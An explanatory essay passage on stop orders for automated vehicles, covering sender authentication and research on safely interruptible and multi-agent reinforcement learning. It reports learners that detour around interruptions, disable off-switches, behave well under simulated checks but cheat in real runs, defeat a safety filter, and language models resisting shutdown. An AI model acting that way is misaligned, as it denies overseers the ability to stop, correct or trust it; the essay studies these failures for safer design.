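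Receiving vehicles can catch some of these errors with their own sensors, as they do with braking warnings. A stop command about a bridge two kilometres away is harder to check because the bridge is out of range of the car's sensors. The car could look for a second source, such as a red signal at the approach or hazard messages from cars nearer the bridge. But waiting for confirmation takes time, and several messages are weak confirmation if they all repeat one dispatcher's mistake.

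Permissions matter more for commands than for notices because a vehicle that obeys a command relies on the sender's judgement, and the signature only identifies the sender.

### The Polish trains

Stop signals without authentication have been misused on the railways. On the evening of 25 August 2023, unauthorised radio signals stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. Any suitable radio on the older analogue network could trigger the emergency stop, because the trains' equipment did not check who was sending. Traffic returned to normal within hours, but similar incidents followed elsewhere in Poland over the weekend.

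The company that runs the tracks said the stops caused only delays and did not endanger passengers. Poland's internal security agency and police opened investigations, and police in Białystok, the site of one of the later incidents, arrested two Polish men. Wired reported at the time that the railways planned to move almost entirely to a digital radio system with encryption and authentication by 2025.

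The designers had a reason to leave the function open. If two trains are heading towards each other, the first person to notice may be a driver, a signaller or a track worker, and a function that any of them can use immediately may prevent a disaster. A false stop usually causes little more than delay, because railway signals keep other trains out of the occupied stretch of track. A stationary car on a motorway has no such protection, so the same open function would be much more dangerous on a road, where an attack would probably cause more than delay.

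### How many people should be able to send it?

The choice is between false stops, in which vehicles obey an order they should have ignored, and missed stops, in which a necessary order comes too late or never arrives. If p is the probability that an order is genuine, a vehicle should obey it when

p × H_m > (1 − p) × H_f,

where H_m is the harm from ignoring a genuine order and H_f is the harm from obeying a false one. Rearranged, p must be greater than H_f / (H_f + H_m). If a missed stop would do 50 times as much harm as a false one, it is worth obeying an order that is only 2% likely to be genuine. If a false stop would do ten times as much harm as a missed one, p has to be above 91%.

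The same reasoning applies to the choice of senders. Suppose, using invented numbers because no one has real data, that an open system produces 100 genuine orders and 10 false ones a year. Restricting who can send orders cuts the false ones to one, but 40 of the genuine ones no longer get through in time. The restriction prevents nine false stops and adds 40 missed ones, so it does more good than harm only if a false stop is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as a missed one. A lower rate of false orders is therefore not enough by itself to justify a restriction.

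One argument for authorising few senders is that every additional credential could be misused. If 20,000 officers can each order a stop, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of losing control of their transmitter to someone who misuses it, there would be two such incidents a year on average. With 100 authorised senders, there would be one a century. A false order to a whole city could trap far more people than the blackout did, and the system would be an attractive target for a hostile state. Someone able to stop a single taxi could do so to rob or harass the passenger.

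The case for wide access is that the first person to see a danger is often a bystander, such as someone who sees water rising in an underpass or a person trapped under a car. By the time a dispatcher has answered the call, checked the location and found the right company, the order may come too late to help. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and most people do not abuse it. People can also usually stop an automated car by stepping in front of it, so a button on the outside of a slow-moving car would give troublemakers little new power.

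Permission to order a stop could depend on how many vehicles the order can reach. This would narrow the disagreement between supporters of wide access and supporters of restriction, because the stronger arguments for wide access concern one car and an immediate danger, while those for restriction mostly concern orders that stop hundreds. A bystander could be allowed to stop a single slow car, and an officer at the scene to stop traffic within a few hundred metres for ten minutes. An order covering a district could require two people in a control room. A vehicle that received a stop message from a sender without the necessary permission could treat it as a warning, slow down gently and check for the danger on its own.

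## Can a driving system be trained not to resist being stopped?

Even a genuine stop order from an authorised sender achieves little if the car has learned to avoid places where such orders reach it. This could happen if the manufacturer trains the driving software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the software observes the situation, or "state", picks an action, such as braking or changing lanes, and receives a reward, a number that the designers have defined. A car might gain points for progress towards its destination and lose many for a collision. Over millions of steps, often in simulation, training adjusts the policy, the rule that selects an action in each state, to raise the total reward. Many methods do this by estimating the value of each action, which is the reward the car can expect from then on if it takes that action. Designers often use discounting,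 which makes distant rewards count for less.

### How a stop distorts the task

A stationary car makes no progress, so an interruption usually lowers the reward its driving system receives in training. If most stop orders come from a transmitter near one bridge, trips over that bridge will score worse, and training may shift the car to another route. This can happen without any intention to resist being stopped, because training favors routes that score better.

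*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns 0. Outdoor work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes carried in.

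Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. If most stop orders came in fog, for example, the remaining data would include little driving in fog.

### Orseau and Armstrong's definition

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the system's own policy, not as an event in the world around it. An initiation function, I, gives the probability that an interruption should start, based on everything that has happened so far. For a car, I could be 1 when a valid stop command has arrived and 0 otherwise. An interruption policy determines what the car does while interrupted, such as braking in its lane. A third quantity, θ, is the probability that the car obeys once the conditions for an interruption are met. The car therefore takes action a with probability

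θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a),

where π_INT is the interruption policy and π is the policy the car is learning. θ is a setting inside the car and has nothing to do with how often people send orders. It must approach 1 as training goes on, so that the car eventually obeys practically every order.

A learned policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some such sequence of θ lets the car learn to drive as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. MIRI, a research institute where Armstrong was an associate, explained that the system should act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The car still stops when an order arrives, because the interruption policy takes over, but its choices before and after the stop should show no tendency to avoid or seek stops.

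### Why Q-learning takes the road and Sarsa takes the detour

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the car actually takes next.

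Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The only difference is that Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken there.

Suppose a road leads to a junction where the best action, driving on, is worth 10. Half the time, an interruption forces the car to brake there instead, which is worth 0. The road itself earns nothing, and there is no discounting. Q-learning values the road at 10, the value of the best action at the junction. Sarsa values it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If a detour is worth 7, the Q-learning car takes the road and the Sarsa car takes the detour. The Sarsa car would take the detour whenever interruptions occurred more than 30% of the time.

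Sarsa learns correctly from its rewards. While the interruptions continue, its car receives a reward of 7 per trip, and the Q-learning car receives only 5 on average. Designers who choose safe interruptibility accept the lower reward because they do not want the car to count stop orders against the road.

A smaller difference between the options can have the same effect. In Orseau and Armstrong's proof, the system can take a path that earns 0.9 at every step without interruption, or one that earns 1 per step except when an interruption forces an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and θ of at least 0.5, it does better staying on the 0.9 path, and more training does not change that.

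Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change, computing the target with an action drawn from the car's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. At the junction that action is nearly always to drive on, so the value of the road rises towards 10 as the car makes fewer random choices.

### Ignoring some orders during training

Both results depend on the car continuing to try every action in every state. If an order always forced the car to brake at the junction, the car would never learn the value of driving on. θ therefore has to start below 1, so the car sometimes disobeys during training.

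Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that is sufficient. On the nth visit to a state, the car picks a random action with probability c/√n and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of a random, uninterrupted choice is then at least c × c′/n. The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the car never permanently stops trying any action. If the probabilities of picking a random action and of ignoring an interruption each shrank in proportion to 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², which has a finite sum, and the car might stop exploring before it had learned the right values.

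With c′ = 1, the car would have a 90% chance of obeying a stop order on its hundredth visit to a state and a 99% chance on its ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes disobedience rarer but exploration slower. This schedule should not be used on public roads, but it can be used in a simulator, where ignoring a stop order harms no one.

The proof also requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. A real car that has hit a wall cannot get back to where it was, but a simulator can restart the trip. Even in a simulator, the result holds only in the limit of endless training, so it doesn't establish how many simulated kilometres are enough.

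### Hiding the interruption in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, tried to remove the loss of reward that comes from being stopped. When someone presses the stop button, the machine halts, but its learning program starts receiving data from a simulation in which the work continues. The program keeps collecting reward there, so it has no loss to associate with the button.

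They tested this on a small grid where a simulated person sometimes pressed the button and moved the robot away from its workplace. The robot earned 10 points for each step at work and lost 1 for each step elsewhere, in runs of 1,000 steps. Without interruptions, it scored 9,967. With ordinary interruptions during training, it learned to go to the button and disable it first, and scored 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone, and its learning program again recorded 9,967, even though the robot physically spent 263 steps away from work or on its way back.

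Ending the interruption is harder because the robot may no longer be where the simulation has placed it. Riedl and Harrison therefore have a non-learning copy of the policy steer the robot back to the most rewarding known location before the original takes over again. When they left out this stage and slightly changed the layout and rewards, the robot disabled the button every time.

On the road, the method would require a convincing simulation of the surrounding traffic from the moment the car was stopped. If the simulated trip went better than real ones, the car might learn to seek stops. The method is more practical inside a training simulator, where the manufacturer could continue a copy of the trip as if no stop order had arrived. But Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the method always works, and a motorway is far harder to simulate than a grid.

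### Which algorithms work around an override?

Q-learning is an off-policy algorithm, which means it can learn about one policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy it follows. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested this distinction with two small neural networks. Each had to cross a tile where an interruption stopped it half the time, unless it first took a longer path to a button that disabled the interruption. The on-policy program, A2C, learned to press the button, but the off-policy one, Rainbow, did not.

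However, Rainbow behaved this way only after a small code change made it learn from the action the interruption had forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. A carmaker would need to be just as careful with its logs. If they record "drive on" when an override braked the car, the software will learn that driving on leads to a standstill.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it avoids overrides. They extended the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning with a function that determines which action the machine executes, given its policy and its state. This function can represent stop orders, speed limiters and damaged steering.

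They distinguish two ways of getting around an override. A system has an "adversarial state incentive" if it gains by moving to situations where overrides are rarer, as the Sarsa car does by taking the detour. It has an "adversarial policy incentive" if it gains by changing its behaviour so that the override doesn't trigger, for instance by driving well only while a supervisor is checking. Which incentives arise depends on what the algorithm assumes about the next action.

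| Algorithm | Assumption about the next action | Gains by avoiding situations with overrides? | Gains by misleading the override? | Disabled the off switch in tests? | Avoided damage to its own control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action follows | No | No | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa (repaired as in Safe Sarsa) | An action from its own policy follows | No | No | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa (standard) | The action actually executed follows | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
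| Evolution strategies | None; the algorithm only compares total rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Another of their experiments shows the second incentive. A program could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in its task, but a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the real run if it cheated in the simulation. Q-learning and repaired Sarsa cheated in both and were caught. Standard Sarsa did the task without cheating in the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep the ones that score best, produced a program that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real run in all 100 training runs. An authority that tests cars in simulation before approving them is better off with the program that gets caught, even though it earns less reward.

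In the test shown in the last column of the table, a program could pick up a small reward that made many of its later actions random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also accepted this damage, because they ignored every difference between the chosen action and the executed one. A car trained the same way might ignore the effect of worn brakes. To avoid this, Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could treat the damage as part of the environment, by recording the action the program chose, and treat only stop orders as overrides. The manufacturer would have to separate damage from stop orders in its training data.

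### Tests on neural networks in 2025 and 2026

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover values stored in tables, but a driving system that takes camera images as input needs a neural network. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safe. Several popular ways of training neural networks use policy search, including A2C, the method used to train the program that pressed the button.

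*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an interruption ends. The researchers trained networks with a memory to steer simulated drones through traffic, let a supervisor take over for a second or two, and compared each flight with an identical one without the override. In 15% of the pairs, the interrupted drone crashed after regaining control, while the uninterrupted one did not crash. Clearing the network's memory after the override made this worse because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

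Giving the network its last chosen action, along with a signal that the supervisor had replaced it, helped. Networks designed to use this information crashed in only 4 to 6% of the pairs. A single 20-step override caused 48% of flights to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with about 30% when the supervisor split the 20 steps into four overrides.

These results come from simplified, two-dimensional flights that did not test whether a drone learns to avoid overrides. But they show that a system can obey a stop perfectly and still be dangerous when it resumes. A stationary car has an advantage over a drone when resuming, because it can observe the traffic for a while first.

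Other recent work tests more directly whether systems accept being stopped, though mostly in small artificial worlds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) extends the off-switch test with two kinds of interruption, only one of which comes through the operators' designated channel. Training with a modified goal produced a program that accepted correction, while standard training did not. A car would similarly need to distinguish authorised orders from interference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained neural networks to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. The networks scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness. A safely interruptible car, which is Orseau and Armstrong's aim, takes whichever road would be best without stops, whereas a neutral car should pick at random between being stopped early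 and late.

Much of the remaining work concerns language models that carry out tasks on computers. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of such tasks to test whether the model complies. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message. The same analysis cautions that these experiments show that resistance is possible, not that it is common. The experiments are weak evidence about driving software trained by other means, but they suggest that a manufacturer using a language model to plan trips should not rely on a written instruction to stop.

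### What the guarantee leaves out for a single car

Safe interruptibility concerns what the car learns to prefer. It holds for any interruption policy, including one that stops the car on a level crossing, so the manufacturer still has to work out where the car should stop. It also does not guarantee that the brakes can slow the car as quickly as the policy requires when the road is icy or the load is heavy.

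Safe interruptibility also doesn't establish that an order is genuine. Orseau and Armstrong mention a "digitally signed message" as one possible trigger, and they do not want just anybody to interrupt the system. But their mathematical results hold equally well if the initiation function accepts forged orders, so a safely interruptible car could still obey anyone with a transmitter.

The definition may conflict with good driving. A car that acts as though no stop will ever come has no reason to prepare for one, for example by staying near the shoulder or avoiding long tunnels that have no shoulder. Brettin and colleagues' rule for remotely driven vehicles requires this kind of foresight. Orseau and Armstrong recognise a related gap for interruptions announced in advance. The system should then arrange its work to limit the disruption, which they think may need a completely different solution.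 For cars, the manufacturer could leave the choice of suitable roads to fixed rules, outside the part that learns.

All of this assumes that only one car is learning. If its neighbours learn too, interruptions to them can also change what it experiences.

### Is an override outside the software enough?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop", where the system cannot tamper with them. In a car, a separate unit could check the signature on a stop command and apply the brakes whatever the learned software requested. Developers would then seem to have no need to worry about what the software has learned about stops.

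This objection is strong. A separate override protects against ordinary software faults as well as learned resistance, and it works however the manufacturer trained the car. Software that never received a stop order in training and does not learn after sale has had no opportunity to learn to avoid one. In one of Riedl and Harrison's tests, interruptions began only after training had ended. The robot lost over 40% of its reward to 50 button presses but never disabled the button.

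However, an override only works when someone uses it. The Sarsa car in the example never interferes with its brake controller and would stop at the junction whenever an order arrived, but it takes the detour, so the orders don't reach it. An override can also be vulnerable to the system it is meant to control. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learning program found inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. That filter was also a learned program, which is a reason to keep the braking unit simple.

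How much this matters depends on what the learned software controls. If it only follows the lane while a conventional navigation program picks the route, it has little opportunity to avoid stop orders. It has much more if it also chooses roads, or if the manufacturer regularly retrains it on records from cars that have received such orders. The manufacturer could check by training one version with stop orders in the data and one without, then comparing their routes on the same simulated trips. If the version trained with stop orders began to detour around the transmitters, that would be a warning sign even if every order that reached a car had stopped it.

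## Why does that guarantee fail between vehicles that learn separately?

The guarantee for a single car relies on treating an interruption as a temporary change in that car's own behaviour, which its training can set aside. For the car behind, the same interruption is a change in the traffic. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this difference can break the guarantee even if every car uses an algorithm that would be safe for a single car. They also proved that one extra signal restores a version of the guarantee.

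### Adam is afraid to brake

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars travel an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars keep learning as they drive. They are rewarded for fast progress and penalized slightly for being too close to the car ahead, so at first they learn to drive fast with a large gap.

Adam, who is cautious, then starts taking over occasionally to brake. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, since it might hit him. Bob never intervenes. Both cars slow down whenever Adam brakes, so Bob's car now does better by following too closely. It incurs the small penalty for this, but Adam stops braking.

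Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's car earns 1 point per step at full speed and 0 while Adam is braking, and loses 0.1 for each step it spends too close to Adam. If Adam brakes only when Bob's car keeps a safe gap, and does so in a share p of those steps, Bob's car averages 1 − p points per step with a safe gap and 0.9 without one. It therefore scores higher by tailgating when p is more than 10%.

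When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, his car would still obey him, but he doesn't dare to brake because Bob's car is right behind him. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could brake to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit.

Q-learning does not prevent this, because it only keeps a car from learning to avoid its own interruptions, and nobody interrupts Bob's car. Bob's car does receive low rewards when it keeps a safe distance, and its data don't show whether the cause was Adam braking or a slow stretch of road.

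### A definition for several learners

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares the policy a car finally learns with the best policy for a world without interruptions. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and common algorithms often fail to settle on a stable combination of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the comparison of end results. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires only that interruptions leave each step of the learning unchanged.

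It has two conditions, which must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the cars do during them. As before, θ is the probability that a car obeys an interruption when one is triggered.

1. Some sequence of θ approaches 1 and still lets the learners try every action in every state again and again, without limit.
2. Given all the learners' current values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update does not depend on θ:

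P(Q_next | Q₁, …, Q_m, s, a, θ) = P(Q_next | Q₁, …, Q_m, s, a).

For example, suppose two copies of the same traffic are in the same state with the same value tables, but the cars never obey interruptions in one copy and obey 90% of them in the other. If Bob's car takes the same action in both copies, the second condition requires each possible change to its table to have the same probability in both.

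The first condition becomes expensive with many cars. To try every combination of actions, all m learners must sometimes explore at the same moment, with none of them obeying an interruption. One schedule in the paper makes each car's exploration rate, and its chance of ignoring an interruption, shrink with the m-th root of n, the number of visits to a state. The formula appears to contain a slip, because the chance that all m cars do both at once then shrinks like 1/n², which has a finite sum. The 2m-th root would work, and for one car it gives the √n of Orseau and Armstrong's schedule. (A second schedule in the paper, based on the logarithm of time, does not have this problem.)

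With the corrected root, if cars ignore every interruption on their first visit to a state, one car needs 100 visits to reach 90% obedience, two need 10,000, and five need ten billion. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed their schedules for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every car at every step, and they expect faster schedules to be adequate in practice.

The definition is also weaker than its name suggests, because interruptions can still make some situations more common than others in training. If the cars could learn any of several habits, interruptions may make them more likely to learn one in particular. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two automated vehicles that meet in a narrow passage and can get past each other in either of two ways, but only if both choose the same one. In a case like this, earlier interruptions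 could determine which way they learn.

### Learners that see everyone's actions

Theorem 2 in the paper concerns "joint action learners", which keep a separate value for every combination of the cars' actions. Bob's car would have one entry for keeping its gap while Adam brakes and another for keeping its gap while Adam drives on. Adam's interruptions make the first combination more frequent, but they do not change what happens after it. Given the state and all the cars' actions, the next state and the reward do not depend on θ, so the second condition holds.

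The theorem requires that each learner can observe exactly what all the others did, that exploration continues, and that the learning rule is "neutral". A neutral rule does not use θ in its formula, and the data it learns from do not depend on θ once the state, the joint action and the current values are fixed. Q-learning and the repaired version of Sarsa are neutral, but standard Sarsa is not.

Joint action learning quickly becomes impractical as the number of cars grows. If each car has five possible actions, a car that learns alone needs five values per state, while ten cars that learn jointly need 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

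A car also has to choose its own action before it knows what the others will do. If Bob's car predicts Adam's next move from how often he braked in the past, the interruptions again affect its behaviour, through that prediction. El Mhamdi and colleagues would therefore extend the second condition to anything the choice of action depends on. Some learning rules for competitors, such as Nash-Q, avoid the prediction but require each learner to know the others' value tables, which rival companies are very unlikely to exchange.

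### Independent learners and the counterexample

An "independent learner" keeps values only for its own actions and treats other agents as part of its environment. Independent Q-learners do not meet the definition (Theorem 3). The proof uses a small game in which two learners each choose between two actions and earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

On the road, these could be two cars meeting in a narrow street. Each pulls over to its own left or its own right, and they get past each other only if both choose the same side. An interruption always sends the first car left and the second car right. Suppose the second car currently prefers right. It goes left only if it does not obey an interruption, happens to be exploring, and picks left at random. The chance of this is

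(ε/2) × (1 − θ),

where ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.1, the chance is 0.05 when θ is 0 and 0.005 when θ is 0.9. It is also the average reward that the first car receives for going left. The first car's estimate therefore depends on how often somebody interrupts the second, which violates the second condition.

In this case the first car should go right anyway, so the distorted estimate does no harm. But if the second car prefers left, interruptions can reverse what the first car learns.

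| θ | Chance that the second car goes left if it prefers right | Chance that it goes left if it prefers left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Any value below 1, after discarding interrupted steps | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Once θ exceeds about 0.47, the first car does better by going right. It will then block the street whenever nobody interrupts the second car.

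### The interruption flag

The last row of the table is Theorem 4. At the end of each step, before the learners update their values, they all receive an interruption flag, a signal that shows whether an interruption took effect on any of them. They discard every flagged step. In the remaining steps, the second car follows its own policy, so it goes left 5% or 95% of the time whatever the value of θ. Independent learners then meet the definition if their learning rule is neutral and they explore enough.

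The same rule solves the problem in the example of Adam and Bob. Without the steps in which Adam brakes, Bob's car earns 1 point with a safe gap and 0.9 without one, so it keeps the safe gap.

The flag doesn't have to identify the car or the reason, but using it can mean losing a lot of data. With two cars and θ = 0.9, only 1% of the steps in the narrow street are free of interruptions. With 100 cars that are each interrupted 1% of the time, 63% of the steps would carry a flag. On real roads, it would make sense to count only cars near enough to affect one another.

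Deleting too much data brings the bias back. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two options, worth 1/2 and 1/3 on average before discounting. The second option sometimes leads to a poor state where someone always interrupts. If the designers delete every run that contains an interruption, only the second option's good outcomes are left. Its estimated value doubles to 2/3, and the program switches to the second option.

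Theorem 4 avoids this because the interruption depends on the situation at the start of a step, not on how the step turns out, and because the learners delete only the interrupted steps and keep the step that led to the interruption. A carmaker that deleted whole trips, or the minute before each stop, would lose this protection.

### Rival manufacturers

The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and its two cars are not from competing manufacturers. Applying it to rival manufacturers is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one. Each company trains its own software without access to the others' values or policies, so car B's software treats car A as part of its surroundings, much as an independent learner would.

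The match isn't exact, because B's radar can measure how hard A is braking. B's maker could use this measurement to learn separate values for when the car ahead brakes and when it drives on, which is a step towards joint action learning. But B cannot observe cars hidden behind a lorry, and no sensor can detect what A's software would have done if nobody had intervened.

For example, B's maker might find 1,000 cases in its logs of make A cars slowing sharply before the same bridge. If A's software had detected a slippery surface, B's software should learn to be careful there too, but that lesson would be wrong if a transmitter at the bridge had ordered the cars to stop. Without a shared flag, both kinds of stop look the same in B's logs.

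On the NIPS page of reviews for *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), one reviewer points out that vehicles of different brands may not exchange information about interruptions "unless some global norm is defined". A company can mark interruptions in its own fleet's logs, so it lacks this information only for other companies' cars.

### Could a braking notice serve as the flag?

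Vehicles already share notices that they are braking or standing still, but these do not indicate whether the driving software chose to stop. For example, a car sets the North American hard-braking flag when it brakes hard for a child, although nobody has interrupted it, but not when it obeys a stop order by braking at 3.5 m/s².

Using such notices as the interruption flag could be worse than having no flag. Suppose the first car in the narrow street discards every step in which the second car went right, because going right looks like an interruption. The second car went left in all the remaining steps, so the first car learns that going left always works and values it at 1, when the true value may be 0.05. Similarly, a car that never trained on hard braking ahead would have little reason to keep a safe gap.

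Suppose, for illustration, that one hard stop in 100 were an interruption. Discarding all the hard stops would lose 99 useful examples to remove one misleading one, so B's maker would do better to keep them all and accept the small bias.

A usable flag would therefore need a small amount of new information, which need not arrive while the cars are driving. Theorem 4 requires it only before the learner updates its values, and a company that retrains its software from logs may do that weeks later. Companies could exchange lists of the times and places of interrupted stops without any radio message. They may not want to, since competitors would learn from the lists how often each company's cars had to be stopped, and B's maker would have to trust that A's list was complete.

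Manufacturers would also have to agree on what counts as an interruption. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard safety system checks every path the driving software proposes and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. When this system replaces the chosen action, that is an interruption in the sense of the theorem, even though nobody outside the car ordered it. One company might flag these cases as interruptions and another might not.

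### How developers train driving systems

Adam's and Bob's cars learn step by step on the road, which commercial systems mostly do not do. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* (Brouet, 2017) reports that even El Mhamdi rejected learning on the road for the driverless shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion. He suggested first training the system in a simulation of the town, then installing it in a vehicle that would explore very little.

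Recent work follows the first half of that advice. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), from a project that aims to run its software on roads in Tartu, Estonia, explains that reinforcement learning needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect in real traffic. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the software learns by reinforcement in a simulator. In the outer loop, an automated critic finds poor driving in the fleet's logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, then releases the new version onto the road only after it passes the company's safety checks.

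Other developers rely more on recorded human driving. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) learns first from labelled examples, then by reinforcement. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trains steering software for driver-assistance products in a simulator built from human driving data.

In these systems, Bob's car could not learn to tailgate during a drive. It could learn this only after B's cars recorded A's cars stopping, B's maker retrained the system on those recordings, and the new version reached the road. This could take months, which gives people time to notice, but the whole fleet would then start tailgating at once.

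A simulator also solves the flag problem for the cars inside it, since the developer controls all of them and can record every interruption. How well this carries over to rival makes depends on what controls the other simulated cars, which is not a competitor's software in any of the following examples. In the basic version of *DriveZero* (2026), the other cars replay recorded trips or follow a simple distance-keeping rule. In another version, up to ten of them run the same learned policy as the main car, with about the same average performance. The teacher policy in *TerraTransfer* (2026) learns entirely from this kind of self-play, using real maps but no recorded traffic.

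Replayed traffic partly protects against the Adam and Bob problem. A recorded Adam brakes where he originally braked, however close the simulated Bob is, so Bob's car cannot gain by intimidating him. Waymo considers plain replay insufficient because the surrounding cars do not respond to its own car, and it prefers simulated traffic that reacts. If that traffic is realistic enough to include drivers who hesitate to brake when a car is close behind them, the incentive to tailgate returns.

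### Which assumptions survive

The theorems assume a finite list of states with a table of values, and learners that observe the whole state with certainty. A real car meets endless variations of position, speed and weather, and a lorry may block its view of the car that matters most.

Neural networks cause a further difficulty. In a table, each update changes one entry, so a learner can discard an interrupted step without affecting the other entries. An update to a network also changes its estimates for similar situations. El Mhamdi and colleagues name this as the next problem to study. They warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into, and suggest training it more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

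The learning rule may not qualify either. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that two widely used simulators for self-play, Gigaflow and GPUDrive, use PPO, an on-policy algorithm, to train a single policy for all vehicles. One of the NIPS reviewers regarded the lack of results for on-policy methods as a major omission. So although a developer could easily supply the flag in such a simulator, Theorem 4 would not guarantee the result.

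Theorem 3, the counterexample, probably transfers to real traffic better than Theorem 4, the positive result, which depends on all of its conditions. A counterexample needs only one case of failure, and cars that misread each other's interruptions in a two-action game have no obvious reason to read them correctly in heavy traffic.

### The cost of forgetting

Brouet quotes El Mhamdi comparing the discarding of interrupted steps to the memory-erasing device in the film Men in Black. But some of the discarded steps are useful for training. Suppose a stop order reaches car A, which brakes in its lane for seven seconds and then stays stopped for 20 minutes. If the flag stays on throughout, car B's training discards the whole episode, including the moment when B had to choose between braking and changing lanes.

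The loss may be small for the braking itself, because human drivers brake hard every day without anybody interrupting them. Cars standing in the middle lane of a motorway are much rarer, and ordered stops could make up a large share of them, so Theorem 4 could remove many of the few examples available. *Alpamayo-R1* finds that driving software trained by imitation remains brittle in rare, dangerous situations where it has few examples to learn from.

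Many developers now do the opposite and seek out interruptions of their own cars. *TakeAD* (2025) collects cases in which an expert takes over from the software, then trains the software first to imitate the expert and then to prefer the expert's choices to its own. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) also learns from takeovers, including imperfect ones. Learning from a takeover makes sense if the person took over because the car was driving badly, but less sense if the police were closing the road, since the car had done nothing wrong and should not learn to drive differently there.

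*DRARL* (2025) tries to separate such cases by looking for the reason each time a robotaxi's software gave up control. It trains the driving policy only if the policy was at fault, using imagined situations with the same cause. A company can attempt this for its own cars because it has their full records, but it would have to guess the reason from outside for a rival's car.

Another possibility is to keep the interrupted steps and label them. A similar signal reduced crashes after overrides in drone simulations by Conrad and colleagues, but each drone received it only for its own interruptions, not for a neighbour's. A label alone would not fix the problem with Bob's car, which would still receive less reward whenever Adam braked and could still prevent the braking by tailgating.

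B's maker could instead use flagged steps to teach the car how to respond once a neighbour is stopping, but leave them out when the car learns which gaps, speeds and routes to prefer. No theorem covers this split, and it would be hard to enforce in a single large network that learns everything together.

It is simpler to use a simulator, where the developer can include as many emergency stops as it likes, provided that the simulated Adam brakes just as often when Bob is close as when he is not. With the earlier numbers, Bob's car then earns 1 − p with a safe gap and at most 0.9 − p without one, before counting any crashes, so keeping its distance is better for every value of p. To make the stops realistic, B's maker would need to know roughly how hard other makes brake and where they stop, which its own cars can observe on the road.
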